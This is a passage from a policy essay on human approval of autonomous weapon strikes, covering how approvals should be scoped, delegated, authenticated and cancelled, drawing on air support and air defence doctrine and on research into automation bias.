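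An approval should also state how far the target may be from where the approver saw it. Many satellite-guided bombs fly to fixed coordinates and miss a target that has moved, so the commander mainly has to decide how large an error in the coordinates to accept. Weapons that search for their targets need a stricter limit. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, fielded in the early 1980s, searched an area based on how far the ship could have sailed since launch. On land, a launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within two kilometres after three minutes, a circle of nearly 13 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle covers about 140 square kilometres, almost as much ground as LOCAAS could search. Letting a weapon look for "the same" launcher across that whole area is, in practice, mission approval.

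The approver's estimate of civilian harm depends on the weapon, and some drones can choose the weapon too. The chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software links drones into groups, told Defense One (2025) that the drones can exchange targets and choose the appropriate payload. If the approver assumed a small warhead and a drone with a large one takes over the target, the estimate no longer applies. The approval should list the permitted weapons or limit their effect, such as no blast beyond the farmyard wall. US controllers can also specify the fuze and the direction of attack. They can choose a direction that would carry an overshooting bomb away from the nearest houses.

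An approval's time limit should start when the approver's latest picture of the target was taken, because that picture may be several minutes old by the time of approval. The rule also has to specify whether the deadline applies to the launch or the strike. A slow drone launched in the ninth minute of a ten-minute approval may not reach its target until the fifteenth.

Whether a second attack needs new approval is easy to overlook. Forces News, a British military news outlet, quotes a Mr Hambling on how a swarm attack might run. A commander picks the targets and the drones divide them up. A reconnaissance drone then checks the damage, more drones attack whatever has survived, and the commander confirms at the end that the job is done. In this account, one approval covers as many attacks as the job requires. But by the second wave, medics may have reached a targeted launcher, or its wounded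 crew may be unable to fight and therefore protected by law. A reasonable compromise would allow one follow-up shot within a few seconds and require a fresh look after that. The American clearance "cleared hot" is stricter because it expires at the end of the aircraft's attack pass.

Some changes should cancel an approval regardless of the time left, such as a civilian coming close, the target moving next to a clinic, or the crew surrendering. An approval can list these changes as specific triggers for the attacker's legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Someone has to work out who or what will notice each trigger. A drone may reliably detect that a truck has started moving but fail to recognise a white flag, in which case a person has to keep watching until the strike.

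An approval can also be cancelled only up to a certain point. Weapons in close air support usually fly for less than thirty seconds, and crews can divert only some of them, and only early in the flight. American controllers treat diverting a weapon as a last resort. The ground commander must authorise it beforehand and the controller must approve a place for the diverted weapon to land, under the warning that "silence is not consent". A drone that can break off and circle leaves much more time to cancel. If the terms of an approval need changing, starting again is usually safest. US doctrine advises controllers to abort and brief the crew again if they want to switch from single-attack to multiple-attack clearance during an attack run.

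### From the commander to the operator

In close air support, the ground commander whom the aircraft are supporting holds the authority to use weapons and delegates it to the controller for specific engagements. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the decision should rest with the lowest-level commander who can make it within the limits of an earlier risk assessment.

The doctrine also gives the controller questions to answer. Can I positively identify the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method harm them less? If not, how many people are likely to be hurt? Is that excessive for the military gain? Do I have to send this decision to the next level of command? The last question makes the delegation conditional. For example, a controller may be allowed to approve a strike on a lone truck, but not on the same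 truck outside an apartment block.

A force that uses autonomous weapons can write the same conditions into its orders. The delegation should name the holder, set an end date, and list the target types, places, weapons and expected civilian harm that the holder may approve. It also needs to specify whether the holder can pass the authority on, and who takes over if the holder is asleep or wounded. Otherwise the crew may find in the middle of an attack that nobody present has the authority to approve it.

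The final approver rarely knows everything that others have checked. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a pilot sent to bomb a fixed target. Lawyers, staff and commanders have already authorised the strike, and the pilot is responsible for carrying it out but not for choosing the target. Horowitz and Scharre argue that each person needs enough information to judge whether their own part is lawful, though not necessarily the whole picture. They reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, which would require "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They observe that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. Their standard is more realistic, but it works only if the approver knows what others checked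 and when. For example, an operator who can see only a building's roof at noon needs to know that an analyst confirmed it was a barracks at nine o'clock that morning.

Senior commanders often have information that the operator lacks. They may know that a friendly patrol is approaching, that an informer is inside the building or that a ceasefire begins in an hour. But staff have to explain the case to a commander who is busy with several other cases, and the target may leave before the commander answers.

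Brady (2020), a US officer, describes a case based on a real strike during Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against Islamic State. Aircrew found an enemy convoy forty kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. Controllers hundreds of kilometres away directed the attack by satellite radio, with single bombs dropped thirty seconds apart and final clearance withheld until the attack run. Brady objects that the controllers used close air support procedures where there was no risk of hitting their own side. He is right that protecting friendly troops could not justify the delay, but distant control might still have been worthwhile if the controllers knew something about civilians that the crew did not.

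When an attack leaves only minutes to respond, someone close to the weapon must have the authority to approve its use. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lets base commanders with delegated authority defend their bases against threats such as small drones, either independently or as part of a larger air defence system. A sensible scheme might let operators approve strikes on drones over an empty runway, but require the base commander's approval for strikes near housing and a higher commander's approval for any strike outside the base.

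A few strikes need two approvals, usually because the necessary authority or knowledge is split between two people. If a target lies in a neighbouring unit's area, that unit must confirm that none of its soldiers are there. If a strike is likely to harm more civilians than the operator is authorised to accept, the operator can confirm what the target is while a commander decides whether the harm is justified. Two people who answer the same question from the same video add less protection, because one misleading picture can fool both. The rule should state what each person is approving and allow either to refuse.

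### Twelve drones and three launchers

Swarms make broad approval tempting because one person cannot direct dozens of drones one by one. *GURU* (2026) describes US field trials in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Ukraine avoided this problem when it sent roughly 100 drones against Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, because each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026).

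News reports about newer swarms do not always make clear whether a person approves each target or the whole mission. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), Swarmer's chief executive says that an operator sets a search area and "commands the drones to attack once the target is located". This is approval of a specific target if the operator sees the target before giving the order, but mission approval if the operator gives the order in advance and the drones carry it out when they find something. The Decoder, drawing on the same Wall Street Journal report, describes the operator marking an area and the drones deciding when and how to strike, which sounds more like mission approval. The sequence was clearer in a British trial reported by RBC-Ukraine, where the swarm found targets that stood in for an armoured column and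 a human operator then gave permission for a simulated bombing.

Suppose twelve drones, each able to strike once, are searching farmland for missile launchers. At 14:00 they find three parked together on a track, with nobody else in view. At 14:04, before any drone has struck, a covered lorry drives up and stops beside the third launcher. The drones' next action depends on what the operator was asked to approve.

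| Unit of approval | Decisions | What the drones may attack | What the approver knew about the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each launcher | 3 | The three launchers | Saw it before deciding on the third launcher |
| The group, for ten minutes | 1, or 2 if the lorry cancels the approval | The three launchers | Nothing when approving at 14:02 |
| Any launcher in the area, for an hour | 1 | Up to twelve vehicles that match the target profile | Nothing when approving at 13:45, before the drones had found any launchers |

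If the rule requires approval of each launcher, the operator has approved two and is studying the third when the lorry appears. The operator can hold back the third strike and, if the lorry is close enough to the others, withdraw the first two approvals as well. The drones can wait for all three approvals and strike together, so approving launchers one at a time need not warn the remaining ones. However, the operator must look three times before the drones strike, and a launcher could fire in that time. If the rule required approval of every shot, the operator would make between three and twelve decisions.

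Group approval takes one decision, and the drones still may not aim at the lorry because it is not one of the three. But they could kill its driver by hitting the launcher next to it, and the operator judged the risk to bystanders when there were none. If the approval lapses whenever a person or vehicle comes within, say, 100 metres, the drones need new approval and the operator decides again with the lorry in view. This requires software that reliably detects new arrivals. Without it, someone has to watch the track for the full ten minutes, which uses up most of the labour that group approval saves.

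Under the one-hour approval, whether a drone attacks the lorry depends on the software. If the software misidentifies the long shape under the cover as a missile tube, a drone may attack without anyone having looked at the lorry first. But if the lorry is a fourth launcher preparing to fire, only this approval of the three lets the drones strike it at once. The other two would require a new decision, and the lorry might launch its missile before anyone made that decision.

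For three launchers parked together, group approval with a short expiry and a working cancellation trigger seems the best option. The approver gives up little knowledge and makes two fewer decisions when nothing changes. The one-hour approval saves no further decisions for these three launchers. Both its advantage and its risk come entirely from vehicles that nobody has found yet.

### "Meaningful human command"

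Some writers propose to stop trying to link a person to each engagement and to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from the problem that some machines act too fast for people to follow and others so slowly that people stop paying attention. She bases her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide.

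A commander would likewise sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system, after working through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can operate in, the missions and limits the commander authorises, who is responsible for what, and what the system must record. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive that explains why, but she does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

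Devitt acknowledges that medical directives, her point of comparison, often fail to produce the results people hoped for, because illness changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. War is at least as unpredictable. But she argues that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement. It borrows from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but letting them decide how. The paper argues that direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. It adds that armed forces already assign responsibility through the chain of command. Wood, of Hamburg University of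 Technology, also argues that forces can permissibly use weapons without human input at the moment of attack.

The objection is that a commander can be responsible for an operation without having judged any of the targets in it. According to Roff and Moyes (2021), the group Article 36 and Human Rights Watch both want human control "over individual attacks". A commander's general intent does not provide that.

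The 2026 proposal describes an unarmed robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to surgery. Its commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway along. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good mission command, and it may be for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient. But if the vehicle were armed and the limit concerned what it could attack, it could kill people before the commander approved.

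An advance directive could still supplement per-action approval by recording who may approve which targets, how long each approval lasts and what cancels it. These decisions would then be made while there is time to think. But the directive cannot show that anyone looked at a particular target before it was attacked. A rule that requires "human command" should therefore state whether a person must still approve each engagement. Otherwise, a commander could satisfy the rule by signing a directive before the drones take off.

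## Carrying out an approval, from request to weapon release

A rule that a person must approve each engagement needs a procedure that crews can follow under pressure. Armed forces already have most of the pieces, because pilots, air defence crews and nuclear missile crews have long needed permission before they fire. For an autonomous drone, the steps would run roughly in this order:

| Step | Question | Who answers it |
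|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Is there something here that might be worth attacking? | Software or an analyst |
| Identification | Is this object a lawful target, and where exactly is it? | Operator or analyst |
| Civilian harm | Who else could the strike hurt? | Operator, or a specialist for harder cases |
| Orders and law | Do the rules of engagement and the law allow it? | Commander or operator, with legal advice |
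| Decision | Should this weapon attack this target now? | Holder of engagement authority |
| Authentication and binding | Did the right person approve an attack on this object? | Crew and weapon software |
| Release | Is everything still as it was at approval? | Operator |
| Abort | Has anything changed since release? | Operator, for as long as the weapon can respond |
| Report | What did the weapon hit? | Operator, then analysts |

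On a small strike, one operator may answer most of these questions, but each still needs a separate answer. A truck can be a lawful target in a place where the strike would kill too many civilians, and a commander can be eager to destroy a truck that nobody has properly identified.

### Finding a candidate and identifying it

The US military already uses software for the first step on a large scale. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for leaders to consider, as ABC 17 News reported from a demonstration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Commanders can also ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, as summarised by GZERO Media (2026), puts the system's capacity at about 5,000 targets a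 day, up from about 1,000 before it included large language models. She warns that the ability to cross-check these targets is eroding.

Calling an object on such a list a "target" is misleading, because nobody has yet decided that it is one. "Candidate" would be a better label until a person identifies it as a target.

Under US doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), positive identification covers both what an object is and where it is. For the radar truck on the wooded hillside, the operator should be able to tell that it is an enemy air defence radar and not a decoy, and that the coordinates are for this truck and not the one behind it. According to the doctrine, failed identification is the main cause of unintended harm in close air support.

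An operator who only agrees with the software's label has not identified the target. In close air support, controllers who cannot see a target may rely on a scout, another aircraft or a drone. But if the information comes from a single source, under the doctrine they should send it through the commander's staff, who check that the target is valid. An autonomous drone that finds a truck and then requests a strike on it is a single source, so the same advice would apply to most of its requests. A patrol's report or a second drone with a different kind of sensor could provide an independent check.

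### Civilian harm, orders and legal advice

US forces use a formal method to estimate civilian harm from larger weapons. Only a certified analyst may produce the estimate, and a commander at the level set in the rules of engagement must approve it. The method doesn't apply to aircraft guns and rockets of 105 millimetres or less, because the danger to bystanders depends mainly on where the rounds land, not on the blast. The crew must still consider whether an attack with these weapons would be lawful.

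The formal estimate leaves out some of the most likely problems, including weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and people who wander into the area. If the radar truck is parked beside a fuel tanker, the estimate covers the drone's warhead but not the burning fuel, so the approver has to look for such dangers in the picture. Few units will have an analyst free for every small drone strike, so a force could prepare estimates in advance for each warhead in typical surroundings and require a new one when the surroundings differ.

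The commander then decides, with advice from a legal adviser, whether the rules of engagement and the law allow the strike. This step may get very little time. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's software at 2.47 a.m. and has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, with thirty of those seconds for the legal adviser. The commander has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, a question the two countries should have settled before anyone switched the software on.

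The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal adviser. Is the target lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI? Is the expected civilian harm proportionate? Where did the data come from, and does it have any known problems? Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever standard the ally's tool reflects? What would the commander ask with ten more seconds? The last question is especially clever because it may bring out a doubt that somebody has noticed but not mentioned. If the answer matters and the target isn't about to fire, the commander should take the ten seconds.

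### What the request should show

The approver sees the target mostly through the request, so a poor request can defeat a careful person. A useful one for the radar truck might look like this:

| The request should show | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence and its age | Video from 20 seconds ago; last radar signal 6 minutes ago |
| Grounds for the identification | Signal matches an enemy air defence radar; raised antenna visible |
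| Other explanations | Could be a decoy; no second sensor has checked |
| Confidence and its limits | Software score 0.94; few tests in woodland; branches hide half the truck |
| Nearby civilians | None visible within 150 metres; farmhouse at 400 metres; no view under the trees |
| Proposed attack | One small warhead, approaching away from the farmhouse |
| Alternatives | Wait for the truck to leave the trees; jam the radar; send a patrol |

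The age of each piece of evidence matters because the two may not describe the same vehicle. If the radar signal is six minutes old, the truck that sent it may have left and another may have parked in its place. A single "last updated" time at the top of the screen would hide the difference in age.

The request should also distinguish "none visible" from "none present". The drone cannot see under the trees, so the request should mark that area as unseen, because the approver could mistake a blank patch on the map for an empty field.

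Confidence scores need the most care. A score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance that the truck is a radar only if tests in similar conditions have shown that the software is right about 94 per cent of the time when it gives that score. Even good test results can mislead when real targets are rare. Suppose the software examines 1,000 trucks, of which 10 carry radars. It flags 9 of those 10, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, or about 20 trucks. The operator receives about 29 requests, fewer than a third of which concern a real radar. It would be more useful to know what share of earlier requests of this kind, in similar terrain, turned out to be correct. If nobody has that figure, the approver should be told.

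The request should include both the original image and the software's marked-up version, because a red box labelled "radar" makes it harder to see the object as anything else. It should also include evidence against the identification, such as the absence of the support vehicles that usually travel with this radar.

### Approve, refuse or ask for more

The approver needs to be able to approve, reject or ask for more information, and asking should take no more effort than approving. If the only buttons are "approve" and "reject", an unsure approver has to guess or reject a target that may be real.

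In close air support, a controller who says "continue" lets the aircraft proceed with its approach but not release a weapon, so the crew can get into position while the controller finishes checking. "Continue dry" lets the aircraft complete the pass without releasing anything, for training or to frighten the enemy. Controllers must not say "cleared" unless they intend a real release, so that a pilot who half hears a transmission is less likely to drop a bomb by mistake.

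The commands "keep tracking", "move into position" and "strike" for an autonomous drone should look different on the screen and require different actions from the operator, because a general "accept" button could approve any of them.

An operator who refuses a request should give a short reason, such as "not identified" or "civilians too close". The software should not propose the same target again until something relevant has changed. Otherwise, an operator who has refused the same request nine times might give in or press the wrong button on the tenth.

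### The right person and the right truck

Once an approval is given, the crew has to know that it came from someone with engagement authority. Close air support has a simple version of this check for attacks near friendly troops. If the weapon has more than a one in a thousand chance of incapacitating one of them, the ground commander must personally accept the risk, and the controller passes the commander's initials to the aircraft to show who accepted it. For a drone, the equivalent would be for each approver to log in to their own account and send an approval message that the weapon can check.

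The aircrew must also attack the same object that was approved. After a controller describes a target, the crew reads back its elevation, its location and any restrictions. If the bomb will fly to fixed coordinates, the crew must read them from the aircraft's or weapon's system and may not change them afterwards. A crew that read from its notes could repeat the correct numbers while the bomb held the wrong ones. If the crew has to find the target by sight, the controller and crew talk until both are sure they are looking at the same thing. Doctrine calls this confirmation "correlation" and requires it on every attack.

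After the operator approves an attack, the drone should send back the image and location of the object it is about to strike, taken from the system that will guide it to the target. The operator, or software that the drone's targeting program cannot alter, then compares them with the approved request. If they differ, the drone should not strike, and the operator restarts the approval process.

### Three types of control

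US doctrine has three types of terminal attack control, the final stage in which a controller directs an aircraft's attack and clears it to release weapons.

Under Type 1 control, the controller sees both the target and the attacking aircraft. The pilot reports "in" when starting the final run. The controller watches the aircraft finish its turn, judges where the weapon would go and only then says "cleared hot".

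Type 2 also requires clearance for each attack, but the controller cannot see the aircraft, the target, or both, perhaps because it is night or the aircraft is too high. Someone or something else must supply accurate targeting information in real time. The pilot still reports "in" and needs "cleared hot" before releasing a weapon.

In Type 3 control, the controller says "cleared to engage", which permits several attacks within set limits. The crew reads the limits back, then reports when it begins and when it has finished. The controller listens and watches between those two reports and can abort the attacks at any time.

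The doctrine warns against reading the type numbers as a scale from safe to risky. Watching an aircraft's nose helps to predict where an unguided bomb will fall, but it is little help with a satellite-guided bomb, which flies to the coordinates in its memory from wherever the pilot drops it. Type 2 with good digital targeting may therefore be safer than Type 1.

Type 2 is the best model for per-action approval because a drone operator seldom sees the drone, depends on sensors for the target, and can clear each attack just before it happens. The operator should focus on what the weapon has locked on to rather than on the drone's flight path. Type 3 is less suitable because it relies on a crew to apply the controller's limits with judgment. Without a crew, it can easily become mission approval, even if the controller checks the screen often.

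Approvers of autonomous weapons also need a qualification beyond being able to fly the drone or find a truck on its video. Under the NATO standard *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), a forward observer may call for and adjust fire but is not qualified to perform terminal attack control. The US Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets compulsory minimum standards for training and certifying its controllers. Approvers should meet a comparable standard.

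### Release, abort and report

Just before release, the operator checks that the target is still there, that no civilians have arrived and that the approval has not expired. If a drone takes several minutes to reach its target, the most important check comes at the start of the final dive. The operator should know beforehand when it will become impossible to abort. Just Security describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that destroys itself on its target, as largely piloted by operators who gave up control only at the final dive. The drone could also keep pursuing a selected target if it lost its data link, so an approver who does not know this may count on an abort button that no longer works. A drone meant to attack only while a person can stop it must break off the attack when the link fails, and the crew needs to plan for that before launch.

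In close air support, the controller keeps the authority to abort under every type of control. Anyone else in the crew who sees a child run towards the target should also be able to call a stop. If the crew stops by mistake, it can lose a target or leave friendly troops in danger, but it can often ask for approval again, whereas it cannot undo a strike.

After the strike, the operator reports what the weapon hit, whether it was the approved object, what damage is visible and whether anyone else was hurt. A report of "target destroyed" leaves out whether the target was the approved object. If the truck is still working, another attack may need a new approval, depending on how the first approval defined the engagement. The report also becomes part of the record of who decided what.

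### "Hold", "tight" and "free"

Air defence crews often have too little time for a conversation about each aircraft, so commanders set standing weapons control orders. Army Study Guide, which reproduces a US Army training task, gives the three settings:

- Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile.
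- Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly.

Of the three air defence orders, only "hold" resembles per-action approval. "Tight" lets a crew choose its own engagements once it has identified an aircraft as hostile, so an autonomous weapon under the same order would be operating under mission approval. "Free" lets the crew fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly, so software under that order could fire at an aircraft it cannot recognise, which "tight" forbids. On land, a rule that let a drone attack any vehicle it failed to recognise as friendly would allow attacks on ambulances and family cars. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

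The self-defence exception under "hold" needs rewriting for autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force, all rules of engagement include a right of self-defence, but it may not extend to defending others, and commanders normally settle that in special instructions. A gun crew under attack can invoke the right. For a drone, the orders should specify whether the software may ever fire without approval when the drone or nearby troops are under fire. Otherwise, one engineer may treat "self-defence" as permission to fire and another may leave it out.

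Air defence also separates the authorities to identify, to commit and to engage. The Air Force says the commander in charge of air defence holds all three and should delegate them to the lowest practical level. Roughly, one person may declare an aircraft hostile, another may send a fighter or assign a missile battery to deal with it, and another may order the shot. A drone unit could do the same by letting an operator identify trucks and move drones into position, but requiring a commander's approval to strike.

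The best feature to copy may be how quickly a commander can tighten the setting for everyone. If refugees start to cross a valley, a single order of "hold" to every drone is quicker than withdrawing approvals one by one. A drone unit should pick words that are hard to confuse over a bad radio. US air defence crews also use "cease fire", which lets missiles already in flight continue, and "hold fire", an emergency order to stop those missiles as well if possible. "Hold fire" is easy to mix up with "weapons hold".

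### Two people and a coded lock

Nuclear weapons have the strictest controls on release. Under the US two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain critical equipment, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. In an underground launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers check that a launch order is authentic and then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another launch centre must do the same.

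The rule protects against a crew member who acts without orders or makes a mistake. Neither officer judges whether the target is a good one, because the president alone decides on nuclear use and doesn't need a second person to agree. A unit with autonomous weapons could likewise require two people to load target profiles or switch a weapon from "ask first" to automatic fire, because one wrong setting could affect hundreds of later engagements. Requiring two people for every strike on a lone truck would take much more effort and might add little protection.

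Locks known as permissive action links keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO, many of which were kept at bases in allied countries. With the locks installed, troops could guard a weapon without being able to use it.

Autonomous weapons could use the same principle. In many units, only written orders require a person to approve each strike, and the drone can fire without approval. If the drone physically cannot release its weapon until it receives a valid approval, the rule is much harder to bypass, whether through haste, a software fault or capture by the enemy. A code that unlocks a drone for an afternoon authorises only the mission, so per-action approval requires each code to work for one engagement and then expire. However, if the lock requires a message from headquarters,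 jamming that blocks the message will also prevent the weapon from firing.

### What current doctrine says about AI

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, the US military's general targeting doctrine, but it has not published the text. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the revision. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new version describes systems in which AI could start some steps under a person's supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from past operations.

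Whether a person approves each engagement depends on which steps the AI may start. A person can still approve every engagement if the AI may only send a drone to look at a suspicious truck or draft a request for a strike. If it may start the strike while a supervisor watches, the arrangement is supervised operation. Amoussou's summary does not make clear which steps the AI may start. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. That statement describes the tools in use now, while the doctrine is meant to guide future ones.

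The US Army has its own targeting method, "decide, detect, deliver, assess", and the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* finds that doctrine on how AI fits into this method is still underdeveloped. Directive 3000.09, which concerns weapon systems, has a similar gap. Just Security finds it unclear where software for "agentic warfare" falls under the directive. The company Scale AI uses that term for AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. A program that ranks targets and proposes attacks may shape a commander's choices more than the software in the missile does.

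The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill was meant to close part of this gap. It would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The article quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". The policy that covers the weapon itself would then also cover the first steps of the procedure, where software selects what people see.

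Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 contains principles but no operating standard for a commander who receives a target from AI. Besides the legal adviser's script, The Cove's article offers four other draft procedures that units could try in the meantime. All are one contributor's proposals, not official doctrine.

The first is a spoken exchange in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the AI model and any concern about its data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising. This helps prevent a commander from authorising an attack without knowing that the target came from a newly updated model. It doesn't test whether the target is real, and after fifty repetitions "confidence 0.94, acknowledged" could become a reflex. The exchange would be much stronger if it included one fact about the target that the commander has checked,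 such as "antenna up, seen on video".

The article also proposes a warning flag for recommendations from a partner's model, a recently updated model or one with training data of unknown origin. The flag leads to extra paperwork and a later review, but does not stop the strike. That seems too weak for per-action approval. If the unit has reason to distrust the software, the approver should have independent evidence before the strike.

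Another draft rule requires a second authority to approve any action above a set threshold, such as a certain level of expected civilian harm. The unit would also set the maximum delay for this second approval. The draft has no rule for what happens if the second authority hasn't answered by then, but under per-action approval the weapon must not fire.

The last procedure is a review after any strike that began with an AI recommendation, with a record of the model, its score and the checks people made. Units would send these records to a higher headquarters. A unit that sees one misidentified truck might attribute the error to the weather, but a headquarters with records from twenty units could notice that the same model keeps misidentifying the same kind of truck.

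## Making sure the approver really decides

A crew can complete every step of an approval procedure without anybody making a decision. For example, the software may propose a truck as a target, and the operator may glance at the red box around it and press "approve". The log will then show a named person, a time and a valid order, even if the vehicle was actually an ambulance. Approval protects people only if the approver has a fair chance of noticing a wrong target and is free to refuse it.

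### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead an operator to approve a strike on a farm lorry because the software labels it a launcher, or to overlook an ambulance because the software hasn't marked it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine. A unit has to worry about both, since refusing to fire at a real launcher can also get people killed.

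Reliable software makes automation bias worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they noticed nearly all the failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of other studies that found the same effect when accuracy was constantly high.

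War can leave approvers little time to check each target. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran in February 2026, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Staff can prepare targets in advance and review many at once, so each may have received much more than 86 seconds of review. But Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check the intelligence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough as AI shortens the time to intervene.

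Fewer people may also be looking at each target. Before 2026, an American corps using the Maven targeting software matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand, according to Kahn and colleagues. That saves a lot of labor, but some of those two thousand might have known something about a building that the twenty do not.

Commanders can also make refusal awkward by judging progress by the number of strikes. Feldstein thinks American leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted. If commanders want the same number of strikes after the best targets are gone, they have to accept weaker ones, and a reviewer who keeps saying no starts to look like an obstacle.

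People's skills can also fade when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent after. The doctors were not assigned at random, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop. Still, analysts who no longer search images unaided may be losing the skill that makes them useful as approvers.

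### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest test of automation bias in a military task, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

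People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. They did so more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well during practice. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This supports teaching approvers more than the basics. However, switching is not always an error, because much of the advice was right.

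In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

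Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in 44 per cent of trials for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may simply have trusted their first answer. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

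The results are encouraging, but the task was easier than most approval work. The participants identified the aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the software's label first. Nobody was tired or had a commander waiting, and the "AI" was only a description on a screen. The cadets may also have differed from the public in ways unrelated to their training.

A trial with a real language model was less reassuring. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. Diagnosis is different from targeting, but general training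 in AI did not stop the doctors from following bad advice.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the airliner had been climbing steadily on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded this correctly. But crew members came to believe the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and one reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack had probably played a major part in the mistake.

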